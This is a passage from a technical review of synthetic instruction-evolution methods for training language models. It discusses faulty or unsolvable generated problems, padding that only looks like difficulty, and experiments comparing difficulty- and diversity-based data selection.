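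GPT-5.2, an independent judge, accepted between 82 and 100 per cent of the problems that had passed the earlier checks, depending on the evolver. A mathematics postgraduate, who was also an author of the paper, then reviewed 127 of the accepted problems and found 126 valid. The review covered only accepted problems, so it doesn't measure how many valid ones the checks rejected.

*CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to make a problem harder over up to eight rounds. It stops when Qwen3-32B judges the result unsolvable or a ranking shows that the problem has become easier. Three experts with PhD-level training reviewed 200 problems and found that 82 per cent of the accepted ones were valid and 90 per cent of the rejected ones were faulty.

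Nearly a fifth of the accepted problems were still bad. Peng and colleagues also found that the judge had wrongly rejected some problems as unsolvable because it couldn't solve them itself. They call this the Verifier Paradox, and it means the judge's ability limits how hard the accepted problems can be.

Peng and colleagues' own example of a correct rejection may be a case of this. The problem is to count the selections from a list of up to 100,000 numbers that meet six conditions on their sum and length. They argue that a program would take too long and that the answer would almost always be zero. But by their formula, the answer is likely to be zero only for lists of up to about 14 numbers, and a list of 20 would have about 57 valid selections on average. Every list has a definite answer, though computing it may be impractical under a contest's time limit.

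Peng and colleagues also sorted about 39,000 failures by their recorded reasons. Two-thirds of the problems were judged unsolvable, and the rest had become easier. Of the unsolvable problems, 8,630 had missing definitions or information, and another 8,142 had conflicting constraints or logic. Together these make up 64 per cent of the unsolvable group, so the faults in the classification and restaurant examples seem to be common. However, the labels depend on the judge's explanations, some of which were wrong.

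Some pipelines don't check whether problems are solvable. *ScaleDiff* (2025) leaves this check for future work and filters the solutions instead. It also removes problems that the base model can already solve reliably. This makes the data harder, but it may also increase the share of faulty problems, since no model can reliably solve a problem that has no answer.

### What faulty problems do to the student

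Faulty problems may do less damage in instruction tuning than expected. Seegmiller and colleagues applied different filters to their 150,000 problems and trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on each filtered set. They then repeated the comparison with 45,000 problems from each set. The scores are averages across GSM8K and MATH.

| Filter | Problems kept | Score with all kept problems | Score with 45,000 |
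|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer used | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| None, majority answer used where there was one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Judged solvable, first answer used | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Judged solvable, answer chosen by a reward model | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |

Filtering made the full dataset less useful because it removed so many problems. When the filtered and unfiltered sets were the same size, their scores differed by at most 0.7 points, so the problems that passed the filter were no better for training. A developer with a fixed budget for generating problems would do better to keep them all.

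This doesn't prove that unsolvable problems are harmless. The solvability filter made many mistakes, so the filtered and unfiltered sets may have contained similar shares of faulty problems. The two tests also contain only problems with answers, so they can't show whether a student has learned to invent an answer when a problem has none.

Faulty problems can do more harm in reinforcement learning, as the SEIF results without a filter showed. Even ordinary reinforcement learning can make a student more willing to answer impossible questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before such training and 8 per cent afterwards. That experiment did not use faulty evolved data, but training on confident answers to impossible problems could plausibly strengthen the same tendency.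 Researchers could test this directly by training one student on an evolved dataset and another on the same dataset after people had removed the faulty problems, then comparing how often each refuses unanswerable questions.

Faulty problems can be useful training data if they are labeled as faulty. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a dataset made by adding contradictions to solvable mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 first tries to find each contradiction from the problem alone. If it fails, it tries again with a description of the planned contradiction, so the dataset can include faults it missed the first time.

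Training on questions with missing premises does not necessarily make a student model worse at mathematics. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested two models after reinforcement learning on such questions. Both solved slightly more hard, answerable problems within eight attempts than before the training, and their answers were shorter, with less unproductive hesitation.

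## Does repeated rewriting produce artificial difficulty?

Repeated rewriting can make an instruction look harder by adding length, constraints or jargon, without requiring more relevant skill. Published examples show how this happens, but not how often it happens across a whole dataset. The clearest sign of damage is an experiment in which a third round of rewriting made the student model worse at following instructions, although it improved at mathematics.

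### Longer problems with nothing more to solve

One of the bad rewrites that Zeng and colleagues collected starts from a problem about Nedy, who eats 800 grams of crackers from Monday to Thursday, 2x grams on Friday, and half of x on each of Saturday and Sunday. The total is 800 + 3x. In the rewrite, Nedy eats y grams from Monday to Thursday, but only after 5 pm, while blindfolded, standing on one foot and reciting the alphabet backwards. The rewrite also adds a hat, sunglasses and classical music. The answer is now y + 3x, which requires the same addition as before.

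Another rewrite adds obstacles to a character's journey without making the problem harder. The original says that Hawkeye is riding an electric bike to visit an aunt, but doesn't ask a question. The evolver adds a battery fault, a toll road, a detour and a thunderstorm warning, but still no question.

A third example, about money, looks more like real mathematics, but neither version can be solved. Tabitha has $50, gives away $15, invests half of the rest, goes shopping and repays a loan. The rewrite changes the tax, discount and tip, and adds a second year of investment. Neither version gives the return on the investment, which is needed to work out how much money Tabitha has at the end. In the rewrite, the shopping now costs $20, but Tabitha has only $17.50 that isn't invested.

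A simple way to spot padding is to delete what the rewrite added and see whether a correct answer would change. Deleting a blindfold from a word problem about crackers leaves the total the same, but deleting "in alphabetical order" from a request for a list of fruits makes any order correct. This test catches only the emptiest additions, because a condition can change the answer and still be trivial.

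Irrelevant detail can also be useful, because a model needs to learn to ignore it. *Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists noisy input as one of the things that make real requests complex. But the noise in real requests is more likely to be a long email thread than an invented detail such as a blindfold.

### Why evolvers add words instead of difficulty

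The in-depth prompts tell the evolver to make an instruction harder for systems such as ChatGPT, but Evol-Instruct never measures whether those systems do worse on the rewritten instruction. A rewrite that only sounds harder passes the filter because it differs from the original and gets a normal reply.

A model told to make an instruction harder often adds to the end of it, because that is the easiest way to comply. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Instruct*, trace this to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue a text. Each addition can move further from the subject, and after several rounds the result may no longer contain a request.

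One example starts with "Implementing effective strategies to curb environmental pollutants in the atmosphere". After three rounds with WizardLM's deepening prompt, the methods are "deeply anchored in cutting-edge quantum and classical scientific principles", and a new sentence has been added in praise of sustainable progress and the planet's ecological balance. The rewrite doesn't explain what quantum science has to do with air pollution. Someone answering it would probably give much the same advice as before, with more technical vocabulary.

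Tree-Instruct is designed to prevent this drift. The evolver breaks the instruction into a tree of concepts, adds a set number of nouns or verbs anywhere in the tree, and turns the result back into sentences. The additions therefore tend to elaborate on the original request rather than come after it. With ten added nodes, the pollution instruction mentions different altitudes, emissions from factories and vehicles, monitoring equipment and the enforcement of regulations.

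GPT-4 rated the rewrites from 0 to 1 for consistency with their originals. In-depth evolving with the deepening prompt scored 0.56, and Tree-Instruct scored 0.69. This supports the claim that Tree-Instruct stays closer to the subject, but the rating doesn't measure difficulty, since an unchanged copy would presumably score close to 1. The tree-based pollution instruction may be easier than the original, because it names several measures that the person answering would otherwise have to think of.

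### Smaller evolvers wrote harder instructions

Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, found that students usually learned more from a smaller evolver's rewrites than from a larger one's. They compared Llama-3.1 evolvers with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2 evolvers with 7 and 72 billion. The seeds were Alpaca for following instructions, GSM8K's training problems for mathematics, and Code Alpaca for programming. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered all the rewrites, so differences between students could not come from a different teacher.

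The table shows how many of the six base models tested after one round scored higher when trained on the smaller evolver's data.

| Test | Llama evolvers | Qwen evolvers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 6 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 6 |
| MATH | 5 | 3 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 4 |
| MBPP | 5 | 5 |

The smaller evolver won 48 of 60 comparisons. On strict IFEval, its average advantage was about 2.4 points in both families. Many of the other differences were only one or two points, and the larger Qwen evolver did as well as the smaller one on MATH.

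Another exception came from an experiment with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the teacher and Qwen2.5 students from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The two smallest students scored slightly lower on IFEval with the smaller evolver's data than with the larger evolver's, and Hui and colleagues think the smaller evolver's instructions were too hard for them. The smaller evolver mostly kept its advantage when the models chose their own rewriting methods, using Auto Evol-Instruct's starting prompt without the optimisation stage.

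To explain the results, they compared the probabilities each evolver gave to its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The larger model's probabilities were higher. They argue that because the larger model follows instructions more reliably, it uses a narrower range of wordings, which makes its rewrites less varied and less complex.

One of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. They rewrote Code Alpaca with sampling switched off, so each evolver always produced its most probable token. A wider range of likely wordings therefore could not add random variety. The smaller evolver still did better, by 39.6 to 37.2 on HumanEval and 36.4 to 33.4 on MBPP. Making the larger evolver's output more random did not consistently improve its results.

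The smaller evolver may have exceeded the word limit more often. In one published example, the seed is a 20-word problem about Weng, who earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. The larger evolver added 22 words and a question about whether Weng would earn more for a full hour. The smaller one added about 60 words, including a weekday bonus, a weekend bonus and a further 5 per cent for finishing within the scheduled time. Counting the added words across both datasets would show whether this is typical.

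The longer version requires more arithmetic, but it is unclear whether Weng finished on time, or whether 50 minutes counts towards a bonus paid "for every hour worked". Depending on the reading, the answer is $10, $10.50, $11.50 or about $12.08.

### The third round

Hui and colleagues then rewrote the seeds three times and trained Llama-3-8B on the data from each round. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated the difficulty of the rewrites from 0 to 100. In the table below, the ratings are for Alpaca, whose seeds averaged 28, and the other columns are test scores.

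| Evolver and round | Rating of Alpaca rewrites | IFEval, strict | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, round 1 | 66 | 35.5 | 63.4 | 11.4 | 48.2 | 37.6 |
| 8B, round 2 | 78 | 36.8 | 64.8 | 11.5 | 48.8 | 39.4 |
| 8B, round 3 | 82 | 33.1 | 65.9 | 14.1 | 44.5 | 40.8 |
| 70B, round 1 | 53 | 33.8 | 63.0 | 7.6 | 43.9 | 36.2 |
| 70B, round 2 | 68 | 32.5 | 64.6 | 10.0 | 42.1 | 36.6 |
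| 70B, round 3 | 76 | 35.1 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 43.3 | 37.2 |

With the 8B evolver, the third round lowered the IFEval score by 3.7 points, or nearly 20 of about 500 prompts. Hui and colleagues also report a significant drop in code, but the student solved seven fewer problems on HumanEval and seven more on MBPP. Both mathematics scores rose.

The researchers blame excessive difficulty for the student's worse performance, because the judge rated nearly 70 per cent of the third-round Alpaca rewrites "very hard", its highest category. This may be right, but the ratings alone don't establish it. The student did best on IFEval when the average rating was 78 and worst when it was 82, which is a small difference in difficulty for such a change in performance. The judge could also have rated some instructions as very hard because they were confusing.

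Weak answers could also explain the fall. The model that rated these instructions very hard also answered them, so its answers may well have been worse in the third round. Hui and colleagues could test this by having a stronger teacher answer the same rewrites. If the student then improved, the instructions would not be the main problem.

### Why did WizardLM keep improving?

In the WizardLM experiments, students' average scores rose with each of four rounds. Several testable differences between the two experiments could explain why only one student got worse.

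The evolver is one possible explanation for the fall. WizardLM used ChatGPT and found no fall, and Hui and colleagues found none in the third round with a 70B evolver. If evolver size is responsible, smaller evolvers should peak earlier when several sizes are each run for four rounds.

The choice of tests may matter just as much. WizardLM's average covers nine tests, not including IFEval. Averaging Hui and colleagues' five scores for the 8B evolver gives 39.2, 40.3 and 39.7 over the three rounds, which removes most of the third-round fall. Running IFEval on students trained on each round of WizardLM's data would show whether its average hid a similar decline.

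Hui and colleagues also applied the rewriting methods in a fixed order, whereas Evol-Instruct chooses one at random for each instruction. If most instructions in the third round went through the same method, that method may have caused the fall. Repeating the experiment in a different order would separate the effect of the method from that of repeated rewriting. WizardLM filtered out some failed rewrites, a step that Hui and colleagues do not describe. Applying its filter to their third-round data would test whether failed rewrites contributed to the fall.

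### Rated difficulty and measured difficulty

A model judge estimates an instruction's difficulty by reading it. Difficulty can also be measured by having models attempt the instruction. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines measured difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that answer a problem incorrectly, so if 30 of 40 models fail, the difficulty is 0.75. For choosing training data, the most relevant measure is how often the student model succeeds over several attempts.

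Ratings of difficulty and actual failures can differ a great deal. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of problems in six benchmarks. Their method, from educational testing, estimates each model's ability θ and each problem's difficulty β together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

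A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of solving a problem with a difficulty of 0, and a 27 per cent chance of solving one with a difficulty of 2. Kordi and colleagues compared these difficulty estimates with school grades, expert ratings, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. Problems with more steps tended to be harder in GSM8K, with a correlation of 0.49, but in MATH the correlation was −0.08. Adding steps may therefore make simple word problems harder but have little effect on the difficulty of competition mathematics.

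*RIDE* (2025), a project on rewriting mathematics problems according to measured difficulty, found somewhat better agreement between people's difficulty ratings and models' average accuracy. The correlation was −0.52, meaning that models tended to make more mistakes on problems people rated as harder. Difficulty estimates based on only 11 models from the Qwen family agreed poorly with both measures, so estimates from a few similar models may be unreliable.

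Model judges may share people's idea of what is hard. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes simple predictors that estimate a problem's difficulty from a language model's internal activations. The best predictors' estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty rankings of competition problems. For GSM8K, where the difficulty labels came from other models' attempts, the best correlation was only 0.58. The GSM8K labels were probably noisier, which may explain some of the gap. But a judge that recognises what people find difficult can still be poor at predicting which problems a student will get wrong.

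These studies used benchmark problems and mostly human ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about evolved instructions. The ratings of WizardLM's data have a related limitation, because they measure how hard an instruction looks and not how often students fail it. Average ratings from ChatGPT, people and GPT-4 all rose from round to round, and in the fourth round they were 7.08, 6.82 and 5.54 out of 10, respectively.

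This would be fairly simple to check for problems with known answers. A student model could attempt each seed problem and its rewrite ten times. If it solved each eight times, but a judge rated the rewrite three points higher for difficulty, the added difficulty would probably be artificial for that student.

A lower success rate would not prove that the rewrite was good, because ambiguity also causes failures. If the answer key for the Weng problem lists $11.50, a student model that answers $10 is marked wrong, even though its reading of the problem is reasonable. The success rate is a meaningful measure of difficulty only after someone has checked that the problem has a clear answer.

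### What do users really ask?

An instruction can be difficult in ways no user would need. The best recent comparisons of real and machine-written requests come from search systems, where real queries are usually shorter than synthetic ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compares 51 real queries with 31 written by models, and finds that the real ones are shorter and more often begin with "what". In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), real queries to one deployed system average 7 words, compared with 10 to 20 for synthetic ones.

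This difference can change which system looks best. In that study, adding a language model to the search step raised coverage by 32.9 points on one set of synthetic queries but by only 14.2 points on real ones. The synthetic queries used a broad vocabulary that made simple keyword search look worse than it was.

Machine-written questions differ from users' questions in topic as well as wording. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares machine-written questions about a collection of documents with questions from a user survey. The machine-written questions covered the whole collection, while users mostly asked about a few immediate needs, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of the users' questions required live information or a refusal, which standard synthetic tests don't cover.

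None of these studies used evolved instructions, and people may write longer requests to a chatbot than to a search system. Real requests can also be much more complex than evolved ones. He et al. built a test of 523 complex instructions from chatbot logs and professional projects, though they also used a model to rewrite instructions for variety. The instructions averaged 676 words, compared with 62 in WizardLM's test set. Much of the length came from documents, structured data and examples that the model had to read.

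WizardLM scored 0.574 out of 1 on this test, close to a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna at 0.569 and below a 13-billion-parameter one at 0.631. Much of the test is in Chinese, which may have limited all three models. Still, the result suggests that training on short instructions with extra clauses doesn't prepare a model especially well for long and messy material.

### Which remedies help?

Xu and colleagues limit each round to 10 to 20 added words, but this does not prevent padding. The pollution instruction grew by only 38 words in three rounds, well within the limit, and still filled up with jargon. The Weng example shows that a small evolver may ignore the limit, though a program could at least count the words and reject rewrites that are too long.

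Length is a poor guide to quality, however. Hui and colleagues tried several ways of keeping only a quarter of the 8B evolver's third-round Alpaca data. Removing the longest instructions lowered the student's IFEval score from 33.1 to 29.9. Their own measure worked better:

IC-IFD = loss(answer given the instruction) / (loss(instruction) × loss(answer))

The score is high when the instruction does little to make the answer more predictable, which suggests that the student has something to learn. Dividing by the loss on the instruction lowers the score of requests whose wording is hard to predict. Trained on only the highest-scoring quarter of the data, the student reached 34.0, a gain of only about five prompts over training on the full set.

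Hui and colleagues' results suggest stopping after two rounds of rewriting for general instructions with the 8B evolver, but continuing for mathematics. Using the same stopping point for all subjects would therefore lose some of the benefit. Testing a student model after every round, as WizardCoder did, could find the right point for each subject.

**Mixing in easier items.** Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Models improved most on levels close to the one they were trained on. When the training and test levels were far apart, training sometimes made the model worse. This suggests that training data should span a wide range of difficulty, as in WizardLM's merged dataset and WizardMath's downward rounds, but the evidence is indirect because the models were trained on single levels rather than mixtures.

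In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), a model reads a web document, invents a user who might have a reason to ask about it, and writes that user's most likely request. Starting from a real document should produce fewer contrived requests, much as real source files keep CodeAlchemy's programming requests concrete. The pipeline then removes requests with low scores on criteria such as specificity and technical accuracy, which makes the instructions clearer but may also remove the short, vague requests that real users often write.

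EvoTD's filter keeps only problems that the student model solves some of the time. This is the most direct protection against rewrites that only look harder, because it discards any problem the student still solves every time, however impressive the wording. But the filter suits tasks with checkable answers better than advice on air pollution, and it doesn't identify why a student fails. So if the hat and sunglasses confuse the student in three attempts out of ten, the cracker problem stays in the training data.

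## Do the gains come from difficulty or from diversity?

Difficulty and diversity both seem to help, but the main experiments on evolved instructions do not fully separate their effects. Some of the apparent benefit of difficulty may come from the longer answers that harder instructions receive. Which matters more depends on how hard the data already is for the student model and how wide a range of tasks it will face.

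### What a clean test needs

A clean test changes either difficulty or diversity and holds the other fixed. It also keeps the same teacher and the same amount of training text. With mathematics problems, for example, researchers could build four datasets:

| | One topic | Many topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Divisors of small numbers | Simple problems on divisors, angles, averages and probability |
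| **Hard** | Competition problems on divisors | Competition problems on all four topics |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of difficulty, and comparing the columns the effect of diversity. Comparing all the cells would also show whether hard problems help more when the topics vary.

The amount of text is the hardest thing to control. If the answers in the hard set are three times as long as those in the easy set, researchers can match the number of examples or the number of tokens, but not both. They would have to run the comparison once each way, or choose easy and hard problems whose answers are about equally long.

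Evol-Instruct's results don't meet this standard, since the task has probably changed at least once in about half of the fourth-round instructions. Many newer methods also raise both difficulty and diversity on purpose. Li and colleagues designed SELF-FOVEATE, which writes questions from documents, to increase both together, so we can't tell from its gains which one helped.

### Adding concepts to an instruction

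Zhao and colleagues developed Tree-Instruct to make an instruction more complex without changing its subject. GPT-4 adds a set number of nodes, each a noun or verb, to the instruction's tree of concepts. For example, adding "canteen", "leftovers" and "budget" to "Suggest a way to reduce food waste" could give "Suggest a way to reduce food waste from canteen leftovers on a small budget."

The number of added nodes controls how much harder an instruction becomes. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 random instructions from a version of the Alpaca data with answers by GPT-4, and made versions with 3, 6 and 10 added nodes. GPT-4 also answered the new instructions, so every set had the same teacher. They trained LLaMA-2 separately on each set, then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval's 805 requests.

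| Training data | Examples | Total tokens | Tokens per example | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 1,000 | 186,000 | 186 | 46.02 |
| Original instructions | 4,000 | 757,000 | 189 | 55.85 |
| 3 added nodes | 1,000 | 386,000 | 386 | 59.53 |
| WizardLM's deepening prompt, three rounds | 1,000 | 557,000 | 557 | 64.20 |
| 6 added nodes | 1,000 | 547,000 | 547 | 66.38 |
| 10 added nodes | 1,000 | 609,000 | 609 | 72.66 |

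The win rate rose with every increase in the number of nodes. The 4,000 original instructions had 24 per cent more text than the ten-node set, yet the model trained on them scored almost 17 points lower. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few complex instructions are better than many simple but diverse ones.

But the comparison is a poor test of diversity, because both the 1,000 and the 4,000 original instructions are random draws from the same dataset. The larger draw comes from the same mix of topics and skills, so it isn't clearly broader. A better test would choose the 4,000 to be as different from each other as possible, or take them from several sources.

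Answer length is another problem. The token counts include both instructions and answers, and ten new nodes add only a few dozen words to an instruction such as the one about pollution, so most of the roughly 420 extra tokens per example must be in the answers. Win rates rise with tokens per example, except in one pair of datasets with nearly equal lengths. This version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for the judge's preference for long answers, so a student that had only learned to write longer answers could have produced much the same pattern.

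The 4,000-instruction student may also have trained on far less text in total than the ten-node student, even though its dataset contained more. Zhao and colleagues trained both students for the same number of steps. If the batches held the same number of examples, each step covered about a third as much text for the 4,000-instruction student, because its examples were shorter.

In another experiment, they added three nodes to instructions in 1,147 of about 6,200 ShareGPT conversations and trained LLaMA-2 on the whole set. The win rate rose from 84.56 to 86.19 per cent. Length doesn't explain this gain, because the new student wrote slightly shorter answers. But the gain is only about 13 of the 805 requests, which could easily be chance.

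The comparison with WizardLM's deepening prompt is fairer on length, because the two methods used nearly the same amount of text. Adding six nodes gave a win rate about two points higher than deepening did. GPT-4's consistency ratings showed that deepening drifts further from the original subject, so its data may have been more varied, but any extra variety brought no visible benefit. However, adding nodes can also make the data more varied, since the pollution instruction gained factories, monitoring equipment and law enforcement.

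### Are the easier versions still useful?

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether students should start with easy instructions and move on to harder ones. Each student spent a third of its training on each of the three levels.

| Order of training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All levels mixed | 62.59 |
| Hard to easy | 65.05 |
| Easy to hard | 70.95 |
| Ten-node instructions only | 72.66 |

They took this as evidence that simple examples matter little once hard ones are available. Answer length could again explain the result, because the two best students ended their training with the longest answers.

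A later experiment in *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025) gave a different result from the Tree-Instruct experiment. It divided a dataset into easy, medium and hard thirds. Training on the hard third worked better than training on either of the others, but training on the whole dataset, in an order adapted to the student model, worked better still. The paper attributes the disagreement to Tree-Instruct's poor curriculum.

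The two results may differ simply because Zhao and colleagues' three difficulty levels are versions of the same 1,000 instructions, so dropping the easier versions loses no topics. Dropping two-thirds of an ordinary dataset removes some topics and skills. If this explains the difference, the two results are compatible, and difficulty helps as long as it doesn't reduce coverage.

### Choosing complex, good or varied examples

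Researchers can also select existing instructions by complexity or diversity, rather than rewriting them, and compare the student models trained on each selection. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* while developing DEITA, a method for choosing small training sets.

Liu and colleagues used evolved instructions to build a complexity scorer. They took 2,000 Alpaca instructions and rewrote each one five times with in-depth prompts from Evol-Instruct. They then had ChatGPT score all six versions of each instruction together, because it tends to give similar scores to instructions it rates one at a time. Finally, they trained a small LLaMA model to predict the score from the instruction alone, so that they could rate a large dataset without paying for ChatGPT to score every instruction.

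They built a quality scorer the same way, using answers that ChatGPT had improved five times. For diversity, they used embeddings to skip any example too similar to one already chosen.

The strong pool had about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, and the weaker pool had 100,000 from Alpaca and three other datasets. Liu and colleagues chose 6,000 examples at a time, trained LLaMA-13B on them, and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench.

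| Selection | Strong pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random, for comparison with complexity and quality | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Random, for comparison with diversity | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| Diversity | 6.17 | 4.68 |

In the strong pool, selecting by complexity gained 0.43 points, while selecting by quality and selecting by diversity gained 0.35 each. These gains are too close to rank. In the weaker pool, quality gained 0.74, complexity 0.64 and diversity 0.34. Diversity's smaller gain makes sense if the weaker pool has many bad answers, because a varied selection will include many kinds of them.

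These comparisons call for caution because two random selections of 6,000 examples from the weaker pool scored 4.93 and 4.34, a difference nearly as large as the gain from complexity. Unless the two experiments used different settings, chance alone can move these scores by more than half a point.

The complexity score also adds up the scores of all the requests in a conversation, so a long conversation with many simple requests can outrank a single complex request. Longer conversations contain more training text and more multi-turn exchanges, which MT-Bench tests.

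### How the measure of complexity changes the result

Liu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate instructions directly, but only for 50,000 examples from each pool to save money. The fair comparison is therefore with their own scorer on the same examples.

| Selection from 50,000 examples | Strong pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's direct rating | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Number of nodes in the instruction's tree | 5.65 | 4.82 |
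| Scorer trained on evolved instructions | 5.73 | 5.29 |

Of the three measures, the trained scorer was best in both pools, but in the strong pool all three did worse than random selection, which scored 5.84. The comparison is reasonable because 6,000 random examples from a random subset are a random sample of the whole pool. Choosing the most complex 12 per cent of 50,000 examples therefore brought no benefit, although choosing the top 2 per cent of the full pool did. Perhaps only the most complex examples help, or the scores are too noisy to tell.

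Measures of difficulty based on the model's own predictions did much worse. Selecting answers to which the untrained model assigned low probability gave 4.06 in the strong pool and 1.89 in the weaker one. Liu and colleagues found that many of these examples had very short answers. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a score based on how much the instruction helps the model predict the answer, did slightly better than random selection in the strong pool but scored only 2.46 in the weaker one.

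*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also finds that difficulty, as measured by IFD, is a poor guide to usefulness. It ranks examples by IFD and by how much they help a model as demonstrations in its prompt, and the two rankings do not agree well. A bad answer can make an easy example look difficult by IFD, just as it can by training loss.

The best result came from combining complexity, quality and diversity. Liu and colleagues ranked examples by the product of their complexity and quality scores, then worked down the list, skipping any that were too similar to earlier choices. With 6,000 examples, the student scored 6.46, compared with 6.35 for WizardLM's 70,000. Choosing more examples improved the student at first and then made it worse. Even a strong pool has a limited number of good examples, so a larger selection eventually includes less useful ones.

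### Counting tags before and after evolution

To measure how Evol-Instruct and their automatic version changed the data, Zeng and colleagues tagged the intentions in 100 instructions from each dataset. They measured complexity as InsTag does, by the average number of tags per instruction, but they measured diversity by dividing the number of distinct tags by the number of instructions. A diversity score of 2.16 therefore means 216 distinct tags among the 100 instructions.

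| Field and seed data | Measure | Seeds | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Alpaca) | Diversity | 2.16 | 3.15 | 3.19 |
| | Complexity | 2.70 | 3.63 | 3.89 |
| | Student's MT-Bench score | 5.95 | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K training set) | Diversity | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.20 |
| | Complexity | 4.82 | 4.90 | 5.54 |
| | Student's GSM8K score | 56.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Code (Code Alpaca) | Diversity | 1.95 | 2.37 | 3.05 |
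| | Complexity | 4.06 | 4.55 | 5.18 |
| | Student's HumanEval score | 57.9 | 61.0 | 64.0 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that data which is both more diverse and more complex trains better student models, but the two measures don't always rise together at individual steps.

In chat, Evol-Instruct raised both complexity and diversity by a third or more, and the MT-Bench score rose by 0.36 points. The automatic version then raised complexity by 7 per cent and diversity by only 1 per cent, and the score rose by another 0.40 points. This seems to favour complexity, but complexity rose by only 0.26 tags per instruction in the second step, compared with 0.93 in the first, so it is hard to see why the gain was larger. Something the tags don't capture, such as the length or quality of the answers, probably contributed.

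In mathematics, the results suggest that the gains come from diversity rather than difficulty. Evol-Instruct raised diversity by 22 per cent and complexity by less than 2 per cent, and the GSM8K score rose by 4.5 points. In code, both measures increased at each step, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Three datasets per field are too few to prove much. A measure unrelated to the scores would rank three datasets in the same order as the scores one time in six by chance. The tag counts are also imprecise. If the number of tags per instruction has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100 instructions has a standard error of 0.2, almost as large as the 0.26 difference in chat.

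The two measures are also linked by definition. Adding a new intention to an instruction adds a tag, which raises complexity and, if no other instruction has that tag, diversity too. Neither one measures how often a student model would get the instruction wrong.

### Recent results on both sides

More recent experiments use better measures of difficulty but still disagree. In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine text and images, using a competition in which only the training data could change, not the model or training procedure. They had the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, try each question 16 times, then trained it on 1,000 examples from the chosen difficulty range.

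| Examples chosen | Correct attempts out of 16 | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 or 16 | 44.0 |
| Random | Any number | 47.5 |
| Moderate and hard | 0 to 8 | 49.1 |
| Hard only | 0 to 3 | 47.2 |

Removing the easier questions helped, but keeping only the hardest was no better than choosing at random. Shin and colleagues also tried to increase diversity by balancing topics or groups of similar questions. None of these selections beat the difficulty filter, and adding diversity constraints to it brought no further gain.

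They rightly limit this conclusion to their own setting. They ran most of the diversity experiments only once or a few times, and one of their diversity variants removed geometry, biology and statistics questions, which makes the data narrower. Nearly half of the test questions came from a single benchmark, and they had chosen the training source partly for its similarity to that benchmark, so a broader selection could do little to improve the results.

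*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, November 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared selecting data at random with selecting it by five measures of difficulty, including how unsure the model was of the answer and how much that uncertainty varied during training. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection often did as well as the difficulty measures or better.

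They think random selection works because it preserves coverage. To measure this, they grouped the training examples into clusters by their embeddings and compared each cluster's share of the full data, P, with its share of the selected data, Q:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. JSD is zero if the selection has the same balance of clusters as the full data. If two clusters each hold half the full data but make up 90 and 10 per cent of the selection, JSD is about 0.10. Students trained on selections with a higher JSD performed worse, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. However, these correlations include selections of different sizes. A larger selection resembles the full data more closely and also provides more training, so size may explain part of the correlation.

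Pandia and colleagues then tested a method that groups the examples into clusters and picks one from each. On the multiple-choice questions, it did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied dataset, it often did better. With a quarter of the data, the student solved 40.2 per cent of HumanEval problems within ten attempts, compared with 37.5 per cent for random selection and about 30 to 32 per cent for selection by four difficulty measures. The differences at that size were small on two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. With only 5 per cent of the data, random selection did better on HumanEval, with 36.5 per cent solved compared with 31.8 per cent for clustering.

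Picking the hardest example from each cluster instead of a random one did not improve results on the multiple-choice tasks, and sometimes made them worse when the selection was small.

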